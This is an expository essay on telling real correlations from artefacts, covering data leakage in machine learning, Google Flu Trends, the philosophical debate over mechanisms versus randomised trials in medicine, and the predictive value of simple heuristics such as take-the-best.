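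More importantly, the theorems only guarantee that some pattern exists somewhere, not that a pattern found in one sample will appear in another. If somebody finds evenly spaced zeros in a string of coin tosses and bets that the next toss at that spacing will also be a zero, the bet wins half the time. A test on new data therefore rejects these patterns as often as it rejects other chance correlations. Calude and Longo do not discuss such tests, and a predictor can pass several of them without contradicting Ramsey's theorem.

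Calude and Longo also argue against predicting from past cases on separate grounds. In a deterministic system, the average time before a state comes back is one divided by its probability, a result known as Kac's lemma. If an urn starts with 100 numbered balls, and each second one randomly chosen ball moves between that urn and a second one, it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average for all the balls to return to the first urn. That is some three trillion times the age of the universe. Systems with many variables therefore hardly ever repeat themselves exactly. But a forecaster rarely needs the whole system to repeat. Calude and Longo mention that by about 1200, long before Newton, some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses from accumulated observations.

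Adding cases to a database makes chance correlations weaker. With n independent cases, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically around 1/√n, so it falls from about 0.1 with 100 cases to 0.001 with a million. But adding variables makes chance correlations more numerous. A table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs of columns to compare, and if none of them were related, about 25,000 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Anderson was therefore wrong that the numbers speak for themselves, because someone has to keep track of how many comparisons were made. But Calude and Longo's theorems give no reason to distrust a correlation that has held up in independent data.

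### Artefacts that survive a second sample

A second sample collected in the same way will repeat any mistake in the collection. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have gallstones and 100 have diabetes, and that the two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A clinic keeps records on the 190 people with either condition. Of its 100 gallstone patients, 10% have diabetes. The other 90 patients all have diabetes, since otherwise they would not be in the records. Gallstones therefore appear to protect against diabetes, and next year's records will show the same pattern. An analyst can catch this error by finding out how each case got into the data and looking for the correlation among people whose inclusion did not depend on either condition.

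The choice of cases can also make a real correlation look stronger than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used machine learning to diagnose autism but left out the borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the reported accuracy was probably higher than it would be for the people a clinic sees.

Series that change over time bring another problem. Any two that both rise will correlate, whatever they measure. Prices and wages in different industries all go up with inflation, for example, and Calude and Longo reproduce a joke graph of two unrelated series with a correlation of 0.95. A standard check is to compare the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. Take these two series:

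10, 12, 13, 15, 16

3, 4, 6, 7, 9

Suppose one series rises by 2, 1, 2 and 1, and another rises by 1, 2, 1 and 2. The correlation between the two series is 0.97 because both trend upward, but the correlation between their changes is −1 because each grows quickly when the other grows slowly. Shared seasonal patterns can also produce a misleading correlation, which can be checked by comparing each week with the same week in other years. These checks can hide a real relation that works slowly, because short-term changes are often mostly noise.

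Ratios can correlate because they share a denominator. The English statistician Karl Pearson pointed this out in 1896. Pick three unrelated numbers x, y and z at random, many times over, and x/z will correlate with y/z, because a large z makes both ratios small. If V is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean, then roughly

correlation of x/z and y/z = V_z² / √((V_x² + V_z²)(V_y² + V_z²))

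Two ratios with the same denominator can correlate even when the two numerators and the denominator are independent. If all three have the same spread relative to their averages, the correlation is about 0.5. For example, crimes per resident and cafés per resident might correlate across the districts of a city just because few people live in the centre. To check, one can shuffle the crime counts and the café counts separately among the districts and recompute the ratios. Any correlation that remains comes from the shared denominator. It may still be useful for predicting one ratio from the other, but it is no evidence that cafés have anything to do with crime.

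### Leakage

A common artefact in machine learning is leakage, which happens when information about the answers gets into a model's inputs or training in a way that will not be possible in real use. The model then does very well in tests and worse afterwards. In one study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

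Most cases are less obvious. Researchers often fill in missing values before splitting their data into a training set and a test set, so the filled-in values carry information from one to the other. Or they choose the most promising inputs using all the data, which brings back the problem of many candidates in a test that only looks independent. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types, each with a fairly simple check.

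| Source of leakage | Check |
|---|---|
| There is no separate test set | Set some cases aside before starting |
| Processing uses all the data together | Split first, and base the processing on the training data |
| The choice of inputs uses all the data | Choose inputs on the training data only |
| The same case appears in both sets | Remove duplicates before splitting |
| An input stands in for the answer | Ask whether it would be known, and fair to use, at the time of prediction |
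| Training data are later than test data | Test only on later cases |
| Related cases are in both sets | Keep everything from one patient or family in the same set |
| Test cases are unrepresentative | Compare them with the population the claim is about |

The fifth check requires knowledge of the subject that software cannot get from the data table alone. Even someone who doesn't know why a predictor works needs to know where its values came from and when.

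Civil war research shows how much difference leakage can make. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil wars, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of them, all published in leading journals, reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, and those same four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

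Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews by researchers who had looked for such errors in their own fields. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. The rates vary widely. A review of studies predicting court decisions and other legal matters found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

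These figures can't give an overall error rate, because people tend to review fields where they suspect trouble. They may still understate the number of affected papers, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the same researchers in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, calls the count of about 650 "a vast underestimate". A paper with leakage can still have reached a correct conclusion, but its test results are poor evidence for it.

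### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is probably the best-known case of a correlation that passed its tests and then failed in public. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google hoped to use people's searches to estimate the same figure within about a day.

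Google's engineers describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested how well each one individually matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. They had 128 weeks of data per region, or 1,152 points. They then ranked the searches and found that the top 45, added together, gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting. Those 45 all appeared to concern illness. Searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu's, ranked lower, and "oscar nominations" was number 81.

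With 50 million candidates, some were bound to match the flu by chance, and the basketball searches should have been a warning. The engineers did test the finished model on 42 further weeks that they had not used to build it, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But those weeks contained another ordinary winter flu season, so a search that people make every winter would pass the test whether or not it had anything to do with flu.

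In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, arrived out of season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google Flu Trends registered only about 3% of the extra illness nationally in this first wave. A team from Google and the CDC found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures was 0.29 during the wave, down from 0.91 before it (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

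Critics called chance matches the likely cause and described the model as partly a detector of winter. Cook and colleagues' data suggest a slightly different explanation, that much of the model relied on things that really do accompany winter flu but did not accompany the pandemic. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the model's search volume, and searches containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. During the pandemic, people searched less for pneumonia and bronchitis than the old relationship implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the illness closely. Nobody can say how much coincidence contributed to the error, because Google never published the full list of 45 searches.

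Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with data from the pandemic, using about 160 searches, most of which mentioned flu. The new version matched the first wave well (a correlation of 0.95), but Google had fitted it to that wave, so the match was not a test of the model. From August 2011 to September 2013, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1%.

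Chance matches are a weaker explanation for these later errors, because the model had first worked reasonably well for almost two years. The overestimates also started well before the alarming news coverage of winter 2012–13, which many people blamed for them. The critics suspected changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so somebody who looked up the flu might also search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for each person who was ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial, though the timing fits well.

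If the critics are right, the correlation was real and Google's engineers changed it unintentionally. No check on the original data could have revealed this, but later monitoring could have if it compared the size of the model's estimates with the CDC's numbers. Monitoring only the correlation between the two would not have shown that the estimates were far too high. Olson and colleagues calculated that in the 2012–13 season the model still accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's national numbers, because its estimates rose and fell at about the right times.

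Comparing Google's model with a simple alternative would also have helped. A forecast based on the CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier, adjusted for the season, was off by 0.31 percentage points on average, while Google's model was off by 0.49. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23, so the searches contained information that the older CDC figures lacked.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 and gave no reason. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the service's reputation became worse than it deserved. They point out that health officials had only the CDC's preliminary figures in real time, and those contained errors too. Even leaving out the disastrous 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected each week's estimate using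 the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, to below that of the preliminary figures. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who had criticized the service, wrote in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that its problems were not inherent to big data.

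## Deciding how much must be known about the mechanism

If a correlation has survived these checks and a randomised trial suggests that acting on it works, philosophers of medicine disagree about whether people also need to know something about the mechanism before concluding that the treatment is effective. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that wants doctors to rely on the best available studies, mostly think they don't. They rank randomised trials at or near the top of the evidence, and reasoning about how a treatment works at or near the bottom.

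### Two views of what is enough

If two groups of patients differ only in their treatment, the treatment must explain any difference in their outcomes. Researchers can match the groups on factors they know about, such as exercise, but not on factors they have never thought of. Randomly allocating patients to the groups helps with both, because in a large trial any given factor will probably be about equally common in each group. A clear difference in outcomes is then good evidence that the treatment caused it. As Wilde explains in *The EBM+ movement* (2023), trials are attractive because researchers can get this evidence while knowing very little about how the treatment works.

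The philosopher John Worrall objects that although each factor is probably balanced, at least one may well not be, just as each lottery ticket will probably lose but some ticket will win. This seems less serious than it sounds, because an ordinary significance test allows for the combined effect of chance imbalances, whatever the factors are.

People who favour trials also distrust reasoning about mechanisms. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) argues that the body is so complicated that researchers seldom identify every mechanism a drug sets off, and that even known mechanisms can respond in unexpected ways. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

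In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Russo and Williamson took a different view, now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. In the version Williamson defends in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019), establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing (1) that the supposed cause A and effect B are correlated even after accounting for every plausible confounder C, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C), and (2) that some mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation.

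The argument for the thesis begins with the many ways A and B can correlate without A causing B. There may be an unsuspected confounder, doctors may have treated the two groups differently, or researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to differ. Williamson adds the premise that if A causes B, some mechanism connects them, and concludes that establishing the causal claim requires establishing both the mechanism and the correlation.

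The premises are reasonable, but they support less than they seem to. If every cause works through a mechanism, anyone who has shown that A causes B can infer that a mechanism exists without separate evidence of it. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, calls discovering mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for inferring causes. He gives the example of raki, a clear Turkish spirit that turns cloudy when people add water. Turks knew for centuries that the water caused this without knowing how.

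### Existence and details

Howick's counterexamples to the thesis are treatments that doctors accepted without knowing how they worked, including aspirin, general anaesthesia, which researchers still don't understand well, and deep brain stimulation for the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease. Williamson answers that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and that trials can sometimes provide this by elimination. If several large, well-run trials agree on a substantial effect, and researchers can rule out chance, bias and the other non-causal explanations, the remaining explanation is that some mechanism links the treatment to the outcome. Researchers don't need to know what that mechanism is.

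Howick suspects that this is circular, because it infers the mechanism from the same effect that the mechanism was supposed to help establish. Stegenga (2022), in *Evidence of effectiveness*, remarks that if a trial can count as evidence of a mechanism, supporters of the thesis require much the same evidence as its opponents do. That seems right. On this loose reading, the thesis is hard to deny but adds little to what a careful trialist already does. If the thesis required details of the mechanism, it would have ruled out using anaesthetics in surgery, because surgeons adopted them before those details were known.

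However, Williamson thinks that trials are very rarely good enough for his argument by elimination. When trials are missing, small or inconsistent, knowing the details of the mechanism can help a great deal. For example, some newborn babies' lungs can't put enough oxygen into their blood, but a machine can do this outside the body. Early observational studies suggested that the machine raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson follows Worrall in arguing that the trials were unnecessary.

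Howick makes a similar concession about large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks them and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier. He thinks this was enough to recommend the treatment, and he questions whether a later trial of its effect on breathing was ethical. He trusts reasoning from mechanism if it has no obvious gaps and takes the body's complexity into account, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

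### Bloodletting, heart drugs and smoking

Bloodletting is a favourite example of the harm that a wrong theory can do, but doctors also had observations in its favour. Under the theory of the four humours, they blamed psychosis on an excess of blood and yellow bile, so it made sense to drain some blood. They also saw patients recover afterwards. As Howick points out, requiring both kinds of evidence would therefore not have protected the patients. Defenders of the thesis can reply that neither kind met a decent standard. That is true, but doctors at the time thought their evidence was good enough, so they could have accepted the thesis and gone on bleeding people.

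The best-known modern case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Many people who die in the months after a heart attack die of an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. Doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress arrhythmias would save lives, so they prescribed them. To test this, researchers enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats and gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and the rest a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

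CAST shows that a plausible mechanism is not enough, which is consistent with the Russo–Williamson thesis because the thesis also requires an established correlation. Before the trial, nobody had established that people who took these drugs lived longer. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, argue that the evidence about the mechanism was poor too, because doctors had little reason to think that fewer arrhythmias would mean fewer deaths and nobody had checked that step properly. The philosopher Bennett Holman adds that drug companies strongly influenced the choice to measure arrhythmias instead of deaths. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents his conclusion that the case does not sufficiently justify ranking statistical evidence above evidence of mechanisms.

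These replies are fair, but they rely on hindsight, as Parkkinen and colleagues partly admit. The gap in the reasoning became obvious after the trial found the deaths. Someone who has to act on a plausible account today can't tell how many such gaps it has, which is a good reason to test the outcome that matters to patients whenever possible.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for the thesis because it had respectable support from both correlations and a proposed mechanism. One study compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found fewer deaths from every cause except cancer among those who took it. Other studies found similar results, and researchers proposed that oestrogen protected the heart by lowering blood fats, widening blood vessels and reducing clots. In 2002 a randomised trial suggested that the therapy did more harm than good, at least for women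 over 60. In the earlier data, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which suggests that the two groups differed in ways unrelated to the drug.

Smoking seems to count against both camps. *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (Wilde, 2022) uses it as a counterexample to the thesis. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. It had considered whether a common cause led people both to smoke and to get cancer, and found that this explanation fitted the evidence less well. The college suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that even in 1976, when scientists had certainly established the causal claim, the mechanism was only plausible.

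A defender of the thesis can say that scientists had not established the claim by then, or that the population studies had already shown that some mechanism existed. Wilde rejects both replies, arguing that the college's proposals would have been out of place if the cause was still in doubt, and that the studies made a mechanism plausible but did not establish one. Gillies would weaken the thesis so that it requires only a plausible mechanism. Wilde thinks this would be a problem for the thesis's defenders, because they hold that a causal claim explains an illness by pointing to a mechanism that actually exists.

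But nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years either, so anyone who insisted on randomised trials would have waited even longer than someone who insisted on a mechanism. The argument over the word "established" also matters less to someone who has to act. Williamson himself allows that people may act on an unproven claim as a precaution, when little would be lost by acting or when inaction is dangerous. This is the same comparison of gains and losses as in the rule q > L / (G + L).

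### Combining the evidence in one calculation

Stegenga tries to settle the dispute with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the hypothesis that a treatment works and E the result of a trial. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the treatment works before the trial. Stegenga treats knowledge of mechanisms as one of the things that affect the prior, along with earlier statistical evidence. The theorem is easier to use in terms of odds:

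odds after the trial = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is again 16 for a positive result if the trial has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If nobody has strong reasons to expect the treatment to work or fail, the prior is 1/2. A positive result then raises the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, so the probability that the treatment works is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the prior is 1/1000, the same result raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999, and the probability is only about 0.016.

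The *British Medical Journal* published a real trial with such a low prior in 2001. Leibovici took 3,393 patients who had been in hospital four to ten years earlier, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone say a short prayer for one group. The prayed-for patients had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays. Hardly anyone believes that the prayer worked, because it would have had to change the past.

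Each side is therefore right under certain conditions. A strong trial can settle whether a treatment works when the prior is middling, as supporters of trials say. An ordinary trial should change the probability very little when well-tested theory has already made it very high, as with parachutes, or very low, as with retroactive prayer. Stegenga adds that judging which situation applies uses knowledge of mechanisms. He concludes that mechanisms should have a modest role even for people who mostly trust trials.

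Howick answers that one can reject the prayer trial on its own evidence. The prayed-for patients did not die less often, the effects that appeared were tiny, and it is unclear whether the author chose those outcomes in advance. If the prayer worked, further unbiased trials would keep finding an effect. The arithmetic partly supports him. With a prior of 1/1000 that prayer works, a second independent successful trial raises the probability to about 20%, a third to 80% and a fourth to 98%.

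This only works if the trials don't share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method guarantees a positive result whatever the truth. Then

P(E | H) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84

P(E | not H) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 3.5. Two successes in a row with the same method also have a combined ratio of about 3.5, because the flaw would explain both. (Stegenga makes the general point that every possible bias raises P(E) and so weakens the evidence.) Repetition then can't rescue an implausible claim, and evidence of another kind, including evidence about the mechanism, becomes much more valuable.

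A low prior can also be a mistake. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers in a Vienna hospital died of childbed fever when medical students disinfected their hands. Many doctors resisted, mainly because he could not offer a mechanism they found plausible. Russo and Williamson cite the episode in support of their thesis, because doctors accepted the finding when germ theory arrived. Broadbent and Howick reply that the doctors should have accepted the evidence sooner. Stegenga agrees, although he defends a role for mechanisms, and suggests the principle that "no philosophical theory should have needless death on its hands." It seems sensible to let a theory about mechanisms greatly lower the prior only if that theory has passed demanding tests, as physics has and the medicine of the 1840s had not.

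The prior can come from past statistics instead of a mechanism. A regulator, for example, might start from the share of similar drugs that have passed their trials. Stegenga allows for such evidence, so his argument shows that background knowledge is necessary, but not that it must always be about mechanisms.

### How the navy lost a cure

Scurvy shows how much a trial can achieve when nobody knows the mechanism, and what can go wrong afterwards. James Lind, a naval surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, began his experiment on 20 May 1747, according to the medical historian Ulrich Tröhler (James Lind Library, 2003). Of the 350 men on board, 80 had fallen ill with scurvy. Lind took 12 patients and compared six treatments, including cider, vinegar and sea water, on two men each. The two who ate oranges and lemons were fit for duty within six days, according to Lloyd's *The Conquest of Scurvy* (1963).

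Lind gave no theoretical reason for his choice of treatments. His trial was also so small that, if citrus did nothing and two of the 12 men were going to recover first anyway, there was a 1 in 11 chance that both would be on the same treatment. But lemon juice had already protected the crew of one ship from scurvy on the first English voyage to India, and a surgeon's manual of 1617 recommended it. Stegenga doubts that anyone in Lind's day had grounds for a middling prior, since nobody knew about vitamins, but experience at sea could have provided those grounds.

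Lind published his results in 1753, but the navy took another 42 years to adopt the cure, partly because of his own mistake. Fresh juice was hard to store, so he recommended a concentrate made by heating the juice for several hours. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and later observers found that the concentrate didn't help. In 1793 a fleet with lemon juice preserved in alcohol sailed for 19 weeks to Madras and arrived without scurvy. In 1795 the Admiralty began to issue the juice generously. The naval hospital at Haslar, which had once treated hundreds of scurvy cases at a time, received only two in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

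In the mid-nineteenth century the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Lloyd is not sure exactly why, but suggests that limes were cheaper and that confusion over the botanical names played a part. People had long called lemon juice "lime juice", so the name did not reveal the change. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) found in animal experiments that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

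Ships could sail for years without anyone noticing that lime juice was a poor substitute for lemon juice, because scurvy takes four to eight months on a poor diet to appear and steam had made voyages shorter. The failure became clear on polar expeditions. The crew of the *Investigator*, who took lemon juice to the Arctic in 1850, stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, who took lime juice in 1875, suffered badly by the end of their first winter. The expeditions surely differed in other respects, but the animal experiments also suggest that lime juice protects less well.

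Doctors then began to doubt the cure itself. Lloyd quotes a Royal Society paper from around 1900 that blamed tainted food and denied that lime juice or fresh vegetables helped. The blog Idle Words (2010), drawing on a fellow explorer's memoir, describes a lecture on scurvy that a doctor on Scott's Antarctic expedition gave a few years later. The doctor favoured the theory that bacteria made the blood too acid. He said there had been little scurvy in Nelson's navy, but "the reason is not clear."

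The navy arguably needed only another trial, comparing limes with lemons. Researchers made essentially that comparison in animals in 1918, before anyone had isolated vitamin C. But the Admiralty had no idea that the kind of fruit mattered, and it couldn't run a trial for every change of supplier, bottle or recipe. Even partial knowledge of the mechanism helps people see which changes need a test. They need to know which ingredient prevents scurvy and what destroys that ingredient, but not the full chemistry.

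### Carrying a result to new patients

The switch from lemons to limes changed the treatment, but more often the treatment stays the same and the patients change. Philosophers have a separate argument that mechanisms are needed when the patients change. Wilde gives the example of benoxaprofen, a drug for muscle and joint pain that worked for the people in its trials but not for an older group of patients. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that an ideal trial establishes what a treatment did to the participants, but denies that this alone shows what it will do to anyone else.

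Petticrew and Chalmers, who defend trials, reply that when good trials in varied groups agree, we should presume the result holds generally unless we have a reason to doubt it. Cartwright answers that this is betting by default and no longer evidence-based medicine. She may be right that it needs a different name, but doctors have to act without certainty, and agreement among varied trials is some evidence. Her objection is stronger when all the trials excluded the same people, such as patients with several illnesses.

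Using mechanisms to decide the question seems circular, because one would apparently have to know already how the treatment affects the new patients to know that they are similar in the ways that matter. To avoid this, Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposes that researchers first work out the mechanism in the group they can study, then compare the two groups only at the stages of the mechanism where they are most likely to differ. For a chemical that causes cancer in rats, they might check whether human enzymes break it down into the same products.

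Williamson illustrates this with decisions by the cancer research agency IARC. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only they have, so IARC did not extend the finding to people. There were no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, but its mechanism in people closely resembled the one in animals, so IARC concluded that it causes cancer in humans. Such judgements can be unstable. IARC lowered its rating of the plasticiser DEHP in 2000 because the known mechanism in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to people, then raised it again in 2011 after researchers found other pathways.

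Howick and two colleagues object that knowledge of mechanisms is usually too incomplete for this and often comes from artificial laboratory conditions. Early research on cholesterol supports their caution. In the 1930s Nikolai Anitschkow had strong evidence that dietary cholesterol clogged rabbits' arteries and that the same mechanism existed in humans. But dietary cholesterol did not clog rats' arteries, which suggested that some animals have a second mechanism that cancels the first. Nobody could tell from the shared mechanism alone whether humans had this second mechanism too. Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing every detail of either.

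Mechanisms can also explain why a treatment harms only some patients. Parkkinen and colleagues describe abacavir, an HIV drug that caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of the people who took it. At first, doctors could not predict who was at risk. Researchers then noticed that the reaction resembled others involving certain immune-system genes, and found that it occurred only in people with one gene variant. Patients now have a genetic test before they take the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer.

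### Drug regulators and cancer agencies

Official bodies use different standards. Stegenga contrasts the European Medicines Agency, which requires randomised trials before it approves a drug but doesn't require a known mechanism, with IARC, which formally considers evidence of mechanisms. In two large studies, for example, people who made the most mobile phone calls had higher rates of certain cancers, but IARC did not regard the causal link as established because evidence of a mechanism was weak. Human studies of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, were still limited when IARC reviewed it again, but IARC reached a firm conclusion because the evidence about the mechanism had become strong.

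The difference can be defended. A drug company can run a trial, and patients lose little if a regulator insists on one before approval. Deliberately exposing people to a suspected carcinogen would be unethical, so an agency that waited for trials would never get them. It makes sense to demand the best evidence that people can ethically get, and to rely more on mechanisms as trials become harder to run. Stegenga notes that drug regulation may also move in this direction. Some supporters of personalised medicine, which tailors treatment to small groups of patients, want drugs approved without randomised trials because the groups are too small for such trials.

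### Accurate systems that nobody can explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London applies this history to machine learning. He points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors still aren't certain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, for instance. He adds that medical theories have been wrong so often that demanding explanations can favour a plausible account over something that works. London therefore rejects the common view that doctors should not rely on an accurate system if nobody can explain it. He concludes that regulators should ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and should limit its use to that task.

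The comparison is a good argument that explanation isn't always necessary, but it has limits. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, whereas tests of a diagnostic or predictive system often measure only how well it matches past records. The networks that learned the asthma pattern matched those records well but would have sent the wrong patients home. To get the kind of evidence that exists for lithium, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors used the system with patients whose doctors did not. London's restriction to a specific task addresses part of this problem if regulators treat predicting deaths under existing care and deciding who gets care as different tasks.

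People also have more control over opacity in software than in the body. Nobody can redesign lithium to make its action easier to follow, but Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model in which a doctor could inspect and correct every curve. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

The hardest problem for the comparison is probably that people can change something important without knowing it, as the navy did when it switched from lemons to limes. A lithium tablet has the same active ingredient in every hospital, and although patients vary, human bodies work in broadly similar ways. But a trained model may depend on details of its input that nobody has identified, such as the settings of a particular scanner. When a hospital replaces that scanner, its staff may not know that the change matters, and they cannot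 find out from the original validation.

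## Using rules of thumb within their limits

A model that takes in thousands of details may depend on any of them, so a hospital's model can fail when the hospital replaces a scanner. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, has fewer such weak points because it uses little of the available information. People keep it because it has worked. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. If he keeps his eyes on the ball and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, he will end up where it comes down. He doesn't need to estimate wind, spin or distance, or know why the method works.

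### Why ignoring information can help

One might expect a rule that ignores information to be less accurate, and to be worth using only because it saves effort. This is often wrong. Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

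Suppose one bus is 9 minutes late on average and another is 11, and each bus's delay has a day-to-day variance of 36. A commuter who doesn't know these averages times each bus on n days. If she takes a separate average for each bus, each estimate has zero bias and a variance of 36/n. If she takes one average over both buses, her estimate will be off by a minute on average for either bus, so its squared bias is 1, but its variance is only 18/n because it uses twice as many observations.

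| Days timed per bus | Error with separate averages | Error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1.18 |

The table leaves out the noise, which adds 36 to every entry. After four days, the single average predicts better, even though it wrongly treats the buses as equally late. The separate averages become more accurate after 18 days. If the true difference were four minutes instead of two, they would become more accurate on the fifth day.

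Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. The more flexible curves predicted those days less well because they had also fitted random variation in the sample.

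### Take-the-best

The heuristic that psychologists have studied most closely in this way is take-the-best, which guesses which of two things scores higher on some measure. It uses yes-or-no cues and ranks them by validity:

validity = right guesses / (right guesses + wrong guesses)

This counts only the pairs in which the two things differ on the cue. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the rule with homelessness in American cities. The table lists the cues from most to least valid, and a 1 marks the value that goes with more homelessness.

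| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To compare Chicago with New Orleans, the user starts with the most valid cue, rent control. Neither city has it, so she goes on to the vacancy rate. Chicago scores 1 on that cue and New Orleans scores 0, so she ignores the other four cues and picks Chicago, which is right. For Chicago and New York, she stops at rent control and picks New York, which is wrong. The rule doesn't depend on whether rent control causes homelessness, so its success would not be an argument for abolishing rent control.

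Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 problems of this sort, such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. They learned the order of the cues from half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. One competitor was multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the known data. Another was tallying, which just counts the cues in favour of each side. A third, called Minimalist, works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the averages:

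| Method | Cues used | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell nine points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, none favoured take-the-best.

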